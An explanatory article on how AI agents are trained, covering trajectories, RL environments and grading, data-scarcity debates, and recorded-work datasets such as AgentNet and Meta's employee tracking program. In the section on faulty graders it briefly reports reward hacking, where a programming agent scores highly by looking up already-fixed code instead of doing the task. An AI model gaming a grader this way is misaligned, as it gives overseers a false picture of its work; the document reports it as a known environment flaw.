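# Training data for AI agents and whether a shortage of it slows AI progress

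## What AI agents are trained on

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions and reading their results. For example, an agent might search a company's accounts for an unpaid invoice, write to the customer and then log the letter. A chatbot that answers a question in a single reply is not an agent. Most current agents are large language models with tools that let them write and run code, search the web or call other programs. Some do computer use, which means operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes one such model, which receives only screenshots. It can press keys, type, click, drag, scroll, wait, ask the user a question and declare the task over.

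A trajectory records everything an agent or person saw and did, step by step, in one attempt at a task. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of programming agents, defines it as a request, the starting state of the software, a sequence of action-and-observation pairs, and a mark of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each new action depends on the request and all the earlier pairs, so a mistake at step 3 is still part of the agent's input at step 30. When a person did the work, the trajectory is called a demonstration. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but few trajectories, and some forecasters expected this shortage to slow the progress of agents. Whether it does depends on what data each part of training uses.

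### Three stages of training

A model learns agentic skills in three stages of training. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of words of text, and many current models also learn from images. It learns what a pivot table is, what a save icon looks like and how people on forums explain a broken formula. Pretraining gives the model many descriptions of tasks but very little practice at doing them.

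The second stage is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. They collect successful trajectories and train the model to produce the same actions in the same situations. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a family of computer-use models, every step of a trajectory becomes a separate training example. The model is given the history up to that step and must produce what came next. Developers usually score only the agent's own output. *Orchard* (2026), which applies the method to web browsing, excludes page contents from the scoring because the aim is to choose good actions rather than predict web pages.

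The trajectories come from people or from a stronger model acting as a teacher, and *Qwen-CUA* uses both. Its human annotators carried out whole workflows on desktops with personal files and histories, and in specialist software such as computer-aided design tools. Although these recordings were paid for specifically to train an agent, they captured the screens and clicks but not the reasons for them. The developers had a model write a plausible line of reasoning for each step, then threw out reasoning that did not fit the action.

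Imitation works well for short tasks and less well for long ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to compounding errors. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so one wrong click can take the model to a screen that no demonstration covered, where its next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

Reinforcement learning (RL), the third stage, addresses this by letting the model make its own mistakes. The model attempts tasks, each attempt (called a rollout) is scored, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The developer must supply the tasks and an environment to attempt them in, but the model generates the trajectories itself. *CUA-Master* (2026), from November, follows the usual order of imitating verified trajectories and then applying RL. The size of RL's contribution varies. In the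 last round of training for *Qwen-CUA*, RL raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770, so the model already had most of its ability when that stage began, though the results of earlier rounds had guided the choice of data.

The stages have also become less distinct. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) adds 70 billion tokens of code trajectory data during pretraining, long before imitation usually begins. Developers also reuse successful rollouts from RL as examples to imitate, according to Barber and Denain, who collected answers from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI.

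### One spreadsheet task, from instruction to update

An RL environment is software, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, in which a model attempts tasks. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the attempt. A single environment, such as an imitation of Excel, might host hundreds of tasks.

Developers prefer to train agents on copies of websites rather than on the live sites. A half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy $5,000 items (Amazon AGI Lab, *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*). When a live site changes its layout, a recorded trajectory that was correct can also become a misleading example. A copy can be reset as often as training requires. In OpenEnv, a common interface for environments, one command resets the environment to its starting state, and another submits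 an action and returns the new observation, a score and whether the attempt is over (Agentic AI Foundation, *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv*, 2026).

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built an environment around Microsoft Excel itself. In one example, the model is given a workbook with two sheets and told that if cell B1 is the same in both, it should copy the value of D1 on the second sheet into the blank D1 on the first. The model has tools for finding and inspecting cells, filling in formulas, clearing ranges, deleting rows or columns and recalculating the workbook, and it can write Python code for anything else. It inspects B1 on both sheets, finds the same street address, and then reads D1 on the second sheet, which holds 15100. It uses a few lines of Python to copy the number across, save the file and reopen it to check that the number is there,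 then reports that it has finished.

That report has no effect on the score. The grader opens the saved workbook in Excel, recalculates it, rounds numbers to two decimal places and compares the relevant cells with those in a reference workbook. If every cell matches, the attempt scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Code can check such outcomes quickly and cheaply, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. For work like a written report, developers use a model with a scoring guide, or human experts, who are slower and cost more.

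A single score gives little information about what the model should change, so Chi and colleagues run 16 rollouts, or attempts, of each task, each with its own copy of the workbook. The attempts differ because the model generates its words and actions partly at random. Some of the failures are instructive. On another task, where the model had to remove certain columns, its code deleted them one at a time from left to right. Each deletion shifted the remaining columns, so later deletions missed the intended ones.

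The update then compares the 16 attempts with each other. This is group-based RL, and the common version goes by the name GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. Each attempt receives an "advantage", its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words and actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a passing attempt has a larger effect on training when passes are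 rare.

This method gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so training discourages the sensible first half of a failed attempt along with the mistake that ruined it. Amazon AGI Lab warns that this can suppress useful behaviour, and recommends partial credit where a grader can detect intermediate progress.

In the full run, Chi and colleagues trained a small model for 60 updates, with 64 tasks per update. This came to about 61,000 rollouts and took some 40 hours on four high-end chips. The model initially solved 12.0% of the problems in a public spreadsheet benchmark. Better instructions and tools alone raised that to 19.3%, and RL then raised it to 23.4%, so most of the improvement did not come from training data.

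### When a task teaches nothing

If all 16 attempts pass, the average score is 1, every attempt's score equals the average, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all 16 fail. In both cases, the developer pays for the computing but the model does not change.

This problem is common. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system for language models, reports that the number of problems the model always solves keeps growing during training, which leaves fewer useful ones in each batch. The system therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. The *Qwen-CUA* developers screen tasks in advance by having the model try each one eight times and keeping those with at least one success and one failure. Amazon AGI Lab suggests concentrating on tasks that the model solves roughly 30% to 70% of the time. Several people told Barber and Denain that they would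 accept much harder tasks, with perhaps one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

A task's value therefore depends on the model that attempts it. Tasks that taught one model a great deal may be too easy for its successor, so developers have to keep finding harder ones, which can each cost hundreds of dollars or more. A task that a model never passes may be broken rather than difficult. Anthropic considers this most often the explanation when the best models have a pass rate of zero. For instance, the grader may look for a file in a location that the instruction didn't mention.

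A faulty grader can also make mixed results misleading. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint with code, where attempts that hit a software timeout scored zero, the same as a bad painting, until the developer excluded them from the comparison. The opposite error is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that robustness against reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment.

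### What the web keeps and what it loses

AI developers collected pretraining text from articles, manuals and forum posts that people had already written for their own reasons. Computer work also produces data, but most of what reaches the web is the wrong kind for training agents. People publish the finished report and rarely the clicks, failed attempts and corrections that went into it.

Even in programming, where so much of the work happens in public, the record of how people work is thin. A pull request (a proposed change to a shared code project) shows which files a developer changed. As *daVinci-Dev* points out, it does not show how the developer found those files, what else they read first, or how a failed test altered the plan. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) similarly says that public code preserves "artifacts, not deliberation".

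Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tested whether the missing process matters. For each of about 300,000 public code repositories, they had a language model invent a history of planning, reading and writing that ended in the real code. They then continued pretraining one small model on several data mixtures that were identical except for 12% of the data, which was either the raw code or a version of the invented histories. The best version of the histories raised the score on a test of short programming problems from 34.8 to 37.2. On a test of the skills that software agents need, the score rose from 29.0 to 30.1. These gains fit the argument but are modest, and the experiment doesn't show how much real records would help, because a plausible story about how someone might have written a program is a poor substitute for a record of how they did.

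Office work leaves less from which to reconstruct how it was done. A published spreadsheet shows almost nothing about how its author built it, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, says that detailed trajectories, unlike text or code, are extremely costly to collect at scale. Tasks are easier to find on the web. Chi and colleagues gathered 18,855 threads from an Excel help forum, where users had attached their workbooks and others had suggested solutions. The threads were little use for imitation because they didn't record anyone using Excel. But a thread with a problem, a starting file and a discussion of the answer has most of what an RL task requires, and the researchers used coding agents to help turn the threads into 5,928 tasks. A developer can therefore be short of demonstrations but not tasks, or the reverse.

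Both also differ from an older worry about pretraining. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality human text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). Epoch AI explained that the date moved because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good as books and papers or better, and because models could train on the same text several times without much harm. The group did not expect progress to stop even when the text ran out, and named synthetic data and more efficient learning among the likely ways around the limit.

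Most of the data that agents train on does not exist until someone records a demonstration or builds a task, so the limit is how fast, and at what price, developers can produce it. A shortage of agent data is therefore separate from a shortage of public text, which is an existing stock that can run out. Ten times as much public text would contain hardly any more recordings of people at work, and running out of text would not stop models from producing new trajectories when they attempt tasks in an environment.

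## Stating the claim so that evidence can settle it

In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search through emails and shopping orders, chase people for invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the form. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gave three reasons to doubt this, and put even odds on an agent being able to do a similar task by 2028. His essay is a good place to start because he states both the argument for scarcity and what might be wrong with it.

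### Patel's argument

Patel's first reason is that long tasks need long rollouts. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, and it has to process images, which takes more compute than processing text. With groups of 16 attempts, as in the spreadsheet example, a two-hour task requires 32 hours of agent work for a single comparison, and all of that work is wasted if every attempt fails. The constraint here is compute and time, so a developer with a million excellent two-hour tasks would still face it.

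The second reason is that no collection of computer-use recordings compares with the internet's supply of text. On this point Patel quoted Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked readers to imagine training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on all the text available in 1980. They wrote that there would be nowhere near enough text, even with all the necessary compute.

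The comparison shows how compute can be useless without data, but it is a poor guide to how long a shortage might last. Nobody in 1980 could have bought the text that people would write over the next forty years. A developer in 2025 could pay people to record their work or build tasks, and Erdil and colleagues proposed both. They were writing about programming rather than computer use in general, and their main complaint was that environments offered few tools and little chance to work with other people. They blamed these environments for the narrow skills of RL-trained models, and called that narrowness "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis.

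Patel's third reason is that training ideas that look simple can take years to work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had published the procedure behind its R1 model, which amounts to RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Yet by Patel's count, OpenAI released o1, the model that began this kind of training, two years after it launched GPT-4. He expected computer use to be harder because the actions are less familiar and there is much less data.

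He acknowledged that he did not work at a lab, and that training on text might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, or RL might need very few examples. Models that write web pages well might also generate millions of toy interfaces to train on. He had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data, but he thought that more compute and more researchers might make up for the shortage of data.

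Patel's main objection to short timelines concerned continual learning rather than data. Continual learning is the ability to improve on the job from feedback, as a newly hired editor does over several months. Bricken had argued that data on white-collar tasks was easy enough to collect that AI would automate those tasks within five years, even if all other progress stalled. Patel replied that without continual learning, more data would change white-collar work little. An agent that makes a poor employee is therefore weak evidence of a data shortage, because it may have had plenty of training data and still be unable to learn its employer's preferences.

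Su (2025), in *Computer Use*, agrees with Patel that the internet mostly holds finished work without the process behind it, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Billions of people carry out complicated tasks on computers every day, and Su sees this activity as the most promising source of internet-scale data. Su worries more about variety. For example, some shops ask for an address before payment and others afterwards, and every company has its own unwritten procedure for expenses. A large collection of recordings could still miss the program that a particular user needs.

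### Four meanings of "data is a bottleneck"

Someone who calls data a bottleneck for agents could mean any of four things:

1. Data are costly.
2. More or better data would improve a model trained with the same compute.
3. The shortage of data slows progress.
4. No amount of spending can cure the shortage.

Few people dispute that data are expensive, but a high price doesn't show that developers get less data than they want. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. They also cite a larger figure for compute, a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

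The best evidence that better data help at the same compute comes from pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training dataset and a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the newer data reached the same score with about a twelfth of the compute, a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency. Newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han caution that larger models may benefit less from careful data selection, and they did not study agents. Even if the result carried over to agents, it would not show that data are the main obstacle, since developers would also benefit from more chips and more researchers.

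The third meaning, that data is a binding constraint, matters most for forecasts. It says that progress is slower than it would be if developers had more data. Testing this requires defining "more", and a reasonable comparison is a world in which developers could expand their supply of good data as easily as they order chips. The shortage matters if progress would be much faster in that world, but it matters little if developers can get nearly the same improvement by spending the money on something else.

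Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", and their interviews suggest why it might slow developers down. One founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking the quality of their work is. Another founder's company could have earned more if it had been able to produce good tasks faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, points out that an industrial process already exists for buying more compute, while spending on environments is hard to increase quickly and effectively. This is good evidence that extra spending is slow to produce more data. We can't tell from it how much faster agents would have improved without that delay, and Greenblatt regards better environments as part of the existing trend.

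Patel never made the far stronger claim that no amount of spending can end the shortage. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described a supply chain of companies building environments to teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. By then he was objecting that a learner close to human ability shouldn't need such environments.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he still calls data a big part of AI progress. But he argues that most improvements in pretraining data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other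 field. If so, AI that can do machine-learning research could make those improvements too. This argument is reasonable for pretraining, but it is less clear that it applies to a task that depends on knowing how an insurer handles a disputed claim.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also accepts that data shortages slow AI progress but denies that they stop it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI does the research. The paper considers what happens when AI invents a new technique. Models learned today's techniques partly from the large amount people have written about them, but a new one would come with no textbooks, blog posts or code. The AI could generate millions of trajectories showing the technique in use and learn from those, though this would noticeably slow progress.

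### How far compute can replace data

How much a shortage slows progress depends on whether developers can use something else instead. Two inputs are complements if more of one does little good without more of the other. For example, a bakery that adds ovens can't bake more bread without more flour. Two inputs are substitutes if one can readily replace the other, as gas can replace wood for heating the ovens.

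Compute can partly make up for a shortage of agent data. A developer short of tasks can run more attempts at each one, or use compute to have models write new tasks. But a model learns nothing from extra attempts once it passes every task it has.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly buyers shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 complements. A standard formula combines the two inputs, here with equal weight:

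useful input = (½ × compute^r + ½ × data^r)^(1/r), where elasticity = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose compute, data and useful input all start at 1, and compute then quadruples while data stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, r is ½, and useful input rises to (½ × 2 + ½ × 1)², or 2.25. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and useful input rises to 1 / (½ × ¼ + ½ × 1), or 1.6. The formula approaches the square root of compute times data as the elasticity nears 1, and the smaller of the two inputs as it nears 0.

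*Illustration: useful input, starting from 1. The numbers follow from the formula and are not measurements of any model.*

| Elasticity | Compute ×4, data fixed | Compute ×4, data ×2 | Unlimited compute, data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitutes) | 2.25 | 2.91 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0 (must grow together) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The comparison with 1980 resembles the bottom row, where extra compute achieves nothing. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra compute still helps, but it can't raise useful input above 2 unless the data also grow. Doubling the data raises useful input in every row, by 30% at the top and 100% at the bottom, so finding that more data helps doesn't show which row is correct. If both inputs grow fourfold, useful input grows fourfold in every row, so a shortage can be fixed even when compute and data are perfect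 complements, as long as someone can make more data.

It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) say that data and compute are complements. They estimate that a developer will soon spend about $2,400 of compute on each task over its lifetime, and argue that it would be foolish to spend that much on a task that cost only $100 to make. This is a sensible argument for paying for quality, but it doesn't measure the elasticity.

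This elasticity may be difficult to measure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity between compute and a different input, researchers' labour, using data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two were complements. Estimates from other industries may not help much either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought argues that compute and research labour are probably easier to substitute for each other in AI research than inputs are in the fields economists have studied.

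### What to observe

Task prices are the most direct evidence on cost. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Greenblatt thought this might be at least ten times too high for the average environment. Most prices reported to Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000. If the price of tasks of the same difficulty and quality rose, that would suggest demand is growing faster than supply. A rise in the average price is harder to interpret because developers keep moving to harder tasks.

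The ratio of data spending to compute spending helps show whether the shortage slows progress, but only when considered alongside prices. Suppose data become four times as expensive relative to compute. Under the same formula, a developer who buys the cheapest mix would double the ratio at an elasticity of 0.5, leave it unchanged at 1, and cut it to a quarter of its earlier value at 2. If data take a growing share of spending as their relative price rises, developers find them hard to replace. If the share falls, developers may be using compute in their place.

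This reasoning assumes that developers can buy as much good data as they want at the going price. If they can't, the ratio may stay low even when they badly want more. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, partly because such spending is hard to scale up quickly. Unfilled orders and long delivery times would therefore be better evidence of a binding constraint than a low ratio alone.

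Outsiders also struggle to calculate the ratio. The $1 billion and $19 billion figures above are for different companies, and labs build some environments themselves. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but there is no separate figure for environments.

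A third kind of evidence is how quickly agents improve in different fields. If a shortage of data holds agents back, agents should improve more slowly in fields with few recordings and environments than in programming, which has many. But fields with more data often have other advantages too. Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't work as his video editor. That could be because developers have little data on video editing, because a program can check a proof more easily than it can judge an edit, or because the model doesn't learn Patel's preferences over time.

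A better test is to follow one field before and after developers invest in data for it. If agents improve faster there than in similar fields that received no new data, and compute grew equally in both, then a lack of data was probably holding them back. If agents improve just as fast in the fields without new data, general progress or skills learned elsewhere are making up for the missing data. To show that money cannot fix the shortage, researchers would need to find a field where developers have spent heavily for years, with good graders and plenty of compute, and still cannot get the data that agents need to improve.

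## Counting the recorded human work

Whether agents are short of data depends partly on how much computer work people have already recorded and what it costs to record more. Researchers usually report the size of a dataset in tasks or screenshots. But a task can last twenty seconds or two hours, so datasets are easier to compare when converted into hours of human work.

### AgentNet and the price of a demonstration

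The best public figures on the cost of demonstrations come from AgentNet, the dataset behind a family of computer-use models. To build it, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *OpenCUA*) recruited 634 people, including students, annotation-company staff and crowd workers, to record tasks, mostly on their own computers. A program running in the background saved a video of the screen, every mouse movement and key press, and the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. The annotators chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 popular applications and websites. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. They did not ask for perfect performances, because a model can also learn from seeing someone notice and correct a mistake.

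One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals, too many to train on efficiently. A program merges them into actions that an agent can take, so a run of key presses becomes a line of typed text and a string of small mouse movements becomes the click it led to. The program then pairs each action with an earlier screenshot. For a click, it uses a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because just before the click the pointer is already on the right button, which would reveal where to click. The finished dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux.

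A model trained directly on these pairs of screens and actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Its training data contained about 27,000 trajectories, including some that the team did not release. Like the recordings for *Qwen-CUA*, these lacked the reasons for each step, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them. Claude also compared the screens before and after each action to find mistakes. Training skipped the mistaken steps, but the reasoning for a later step could mention the mistake and correct it. Adding this reasoning, several past screenshots and some general training data raised the score to 18.5% with about the same number of trajectories. In another test that changed only the style of reasoning, the longer, self-correcting style raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. Better processing can therefore make the same recordings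 much more useful, and in this case it cost about 60 cents per task.

More recordings also raised scores. Under the full method, the OSWorld score rose from 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories to 18.5% with 27,000 from all three operating systems. In separate tests on three benchmarks, going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories raised the average score by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories raised it by 125%. In each comparison, doubling the data multiplied the score by roughly 1.4. That rate can't continue for long because no score can exceed 100%, but scores kept rising across the range the researchers tested. The models were small and still failed most tasks.

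Larger models scored higher after training on the demonstrations. With about 38,000 trajectories each, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 26.6% on a corrected version of OSWorld and one with 32 billion scored 34.8%. Their training schedules also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0%, but it was also trained on more human recordings and on 8,000 trajectories that other AI models had produced.

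Annotation took six months of part-time work and cost about $20,000. Adding the synthetic reasoning raised the total to about $32,000. Annotators completed roughly ten tasks an hour, so the 22,625 tasks took about 2,260 hours, at around $9 an hour. That rate paid for everyday tasks done by people who, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, did not always know the most efficient way to do them. Hiring an experienced accountant or engineer would cost far more.

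The annotators signed consent forms and could review everything before uploading it. Staff and a language model then checked the recordings and rejected any that contained private information. The researchers accept that the dataset is less representative because people who dislike the terms don't take part. The rules also exclude much of what office workers handle every day, such as payslips and customers' records.

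### How large the open datasets are

*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced VideoCUA, a set of about 10,000 demonstrations in 87 desktop programs. Unlike datasets that keep only selected screenshots, it has continuous video at 30 frames per second, about 55 hours in total, or 20 seconds per task. The paper describes this as more than 2.5 times the size of the largest earlier open dataset, ScaleCUA, whose 2 million screenshots it equates to less than 20 hours of video.

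That comparison is misleading as a measure of human work because it treats the screenshots as consecutive video frames at 30 per second. Computer-use datasets often keep about one screenshot per action, and people take much longer than a thirtieth of a second per action.

McNally's *Cursor Streams* (2026), which combines three open collections of human recordings, including most of VideoCUA, allows a better conversion. Its 156 hours contain 60,302 mouse-button presses, or about one every nine seconds. People also type and scroll between clicks, so one action every five to ten seconds is a reasonable guess. At that rate, ScaleCUA's screenshots would cover about 2,800 to 5,600 hours if each marked a separate action, and AgentNet's roughly 421,000 steps would cover about 600 to 1,200 hours. The AgentNet estimate is consistent with the 2,260 hours that annotators worked, which included time spent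 reviewing their recordings.

Another open dataset, *CAD 1000 Hours*, contains 597 recorded tasks in ten programs for engineering, architecture and design. They last 1.7 hours on average, so the dataset holds about as many hours as AgentNet, which has 38 times as many tasks. Each task comes with a log of mouse and keyboard input, instructions, starting files, the finished work and scoring criteria, so a developer could use it as a demonstration or turn it into an RL task. The design recordings are more useful than AgentNet's for teaching an agent to keep going for an hour or more, but half of the recorded time is in AutoCAD.

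### Video without action labels

People have also posted millions of hours of screen video online, including coding livestreams, film editing and video games. These videos contain no record of the user's actions, such as the double-click that opens a file, so developers can't use them directly as demonstrations.

An inverse dynamics model can fill in the actions missing from a video. An agent has to choose its next action from what has happened so far, but an inverse dynamics model also uses what happened afterwards. If a letter K appears in a text box, for example, someone probably pressed the K key. Recognising a past action is usually easier than choosing a good one, so a relatively small set of recordings with known actions may be enough to train the model. The developer then uses the model to label a much larger collection of video and trains an agent on it.

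OpenAI was the first to do this at scale, in its 2022 work on the video game Minecraft, according to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. It used a small amount of data from contractors to train an inverse dynamics model, which let it produce a competent player from video. The player could consider only the last six seconds of the game, which would be far too little for most office work.

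Other developers have extended the method beyond Minecraft. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* learned from 267 hours of play in 29 PC games. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* infers actions from recordings of Mac desktops, using ten screenshots at a time, which cover about two seconds. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts training data from public screen recordings, because they considered manual annotation at scale too expensive.

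Desktop actions can be hard to recover from screen recordings. McNally notes that a click may be visible only as a change under the pointer lasting two or three frames. McNally trained a small model on 320 sessions to find clicks, and it scored 0.56 on new recordings, where 1 would mean finding every click with no false detections. A detection counted as correct if it was within about a quarter of a second of the actual click. Copying text is even harder to detect, because often nothing on the screen changes until the person pastes it.

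Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, has used far more data. It trained its inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled. To label a new clip, the model starts with all the actions blank, fills in those it is most confident about, and uses them to work out the rest over several rounds. Because it processes the whole clip at once, it can infer an earlier copy from a later paste.

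The company used this model to label 11 million hours of video and trained FDM-1, its computer-use model, on part of that video. FDM-1 predicts the next key press or mouse movement from the earlier video and actions. It does not write out reasoning, and the company did not build it on an existing language model. FDM-1 encodes video compactly, so it can take in about 1 hour and 40 minutes at a time.

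To check the inferred labels, the company compared training on them with training on the contractors' recordings. The inferred labels gave better results at hitting targets with the mouse and operating on-screen controls. Typing and verbal skills improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. The contractors' recordings began to repeat early in training, so training on them stopped sooner.

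In demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app by trying as many different screens as possible. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it used arrow keys to steer a car around a block in San Francisco.

Standard Intelligence concludes that computer use is now short of compute rather than data. Its results support this for mouse control but are much weaker evidence for office work. The company did not report a score on OSWorld or a similar test, and none of its demonstrations closely resembles preparing a tax return. Online video also tends to lack the instruction the person was following and a check that the result was right, both of which a good demonstration would include. The company has a large amount of transcribed speech, but says that most actions have no transcript before them. People who edit films or write code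 also post far more video of their work than people who process insurance claims.

### Records of people at work

Employers can record the kinds of work that people rarely post online. In April 2026, Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a program that would record their computer use to train AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the computers of employees in the United States. A spokesman said the software covered only certain applications.

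Meta's chief technology officer told employees that they could not opt out of the tracking on their work laptops. Meta left out its European staff because privacy laws and worker protections there prevent this kind of tracking. Critics saw the program as workplace surveillance under a different name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap it. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

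Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the program, as Stan (2026) reported on 23 June in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. It was still not running two months later. Business Standard reported in September that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if the program returned, and that it had not revealed whether it had used the data to train any models. The suspension came after Meta failed to protect the data and win employees' consent, and the cost of recording played no part in it.

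Developers can also buy records of work that people have already done. According to TechSpot, SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, has opened a marketplace where founders can license their source code, emails, documents and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. One seller was the transcription company cielo24, whose 13 years of records included Slack jokes, emails and tickets from Jira, a program for tracking work, according to a Forbes account quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing the same Forbes reporting, puts the price of such archives at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

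These archives rarely record clicks, so they are a poor source of demonstrations. But they can show who asked for a piece of work, which documents people used and what went wrong. Those details could help a developer write realistic tasks and fill a simulated office with believable files.

Workers may have little say in the sale of their messages. Landymore points out in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that an employer keeps control of workers' data even after it goes out of business. Even a company's permission may not be enough to share the messages. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack had blocked other software firms from searching or storing messages even when the customer allowed it.

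### A rough comparison in hours

Comparing these sources requires some assumptions. Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, so it had around 80,000 employees. Suppose half of them were in the United States, and the software recorded each for four hours a day. The program ran for about two months after the announcement, or 40 working days. The total would then be 40,000 × 4 × 40, or 6.4 million hours. The true figure could be several times lower if Meta installed the software gradually or covered few applications.

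Suppose a company archive covers 30 people who each spent four hours a day at a computer, 230 days a year for 13 years. Their messages and documents would describe the results of about 360,000 hours of work but would not record the work itself.

*Estimated hours of computer work in each source. The figures for AgentNet, Meta and the archive depend on the assumptions above.*

| Source | Hours | Mouse and keyboard actions | Instructions for the task |
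|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCUA | 55 | Recorded | Yes |
| *Cursor Streams* (includes most of VideoCUA) | 156 | Mouse clicks recorded | Yes |
| AgentNet | 600–1,200 | Recorded | Yes |
| *CAD 1000 Hours* | 1,022 | Recorded | Yes |
| Contractors' recordings for FDM-1 | 40,000 | Recorded | Not stated |
| Illustrative company archive | 360,000 (described, not recorded) | None | Some, in messages |
| Meta's program over two months | 6.4 million | Recorded | Not stated |
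| Video collection for FDM-1 | 11 million | Inferred | Mostly missing |

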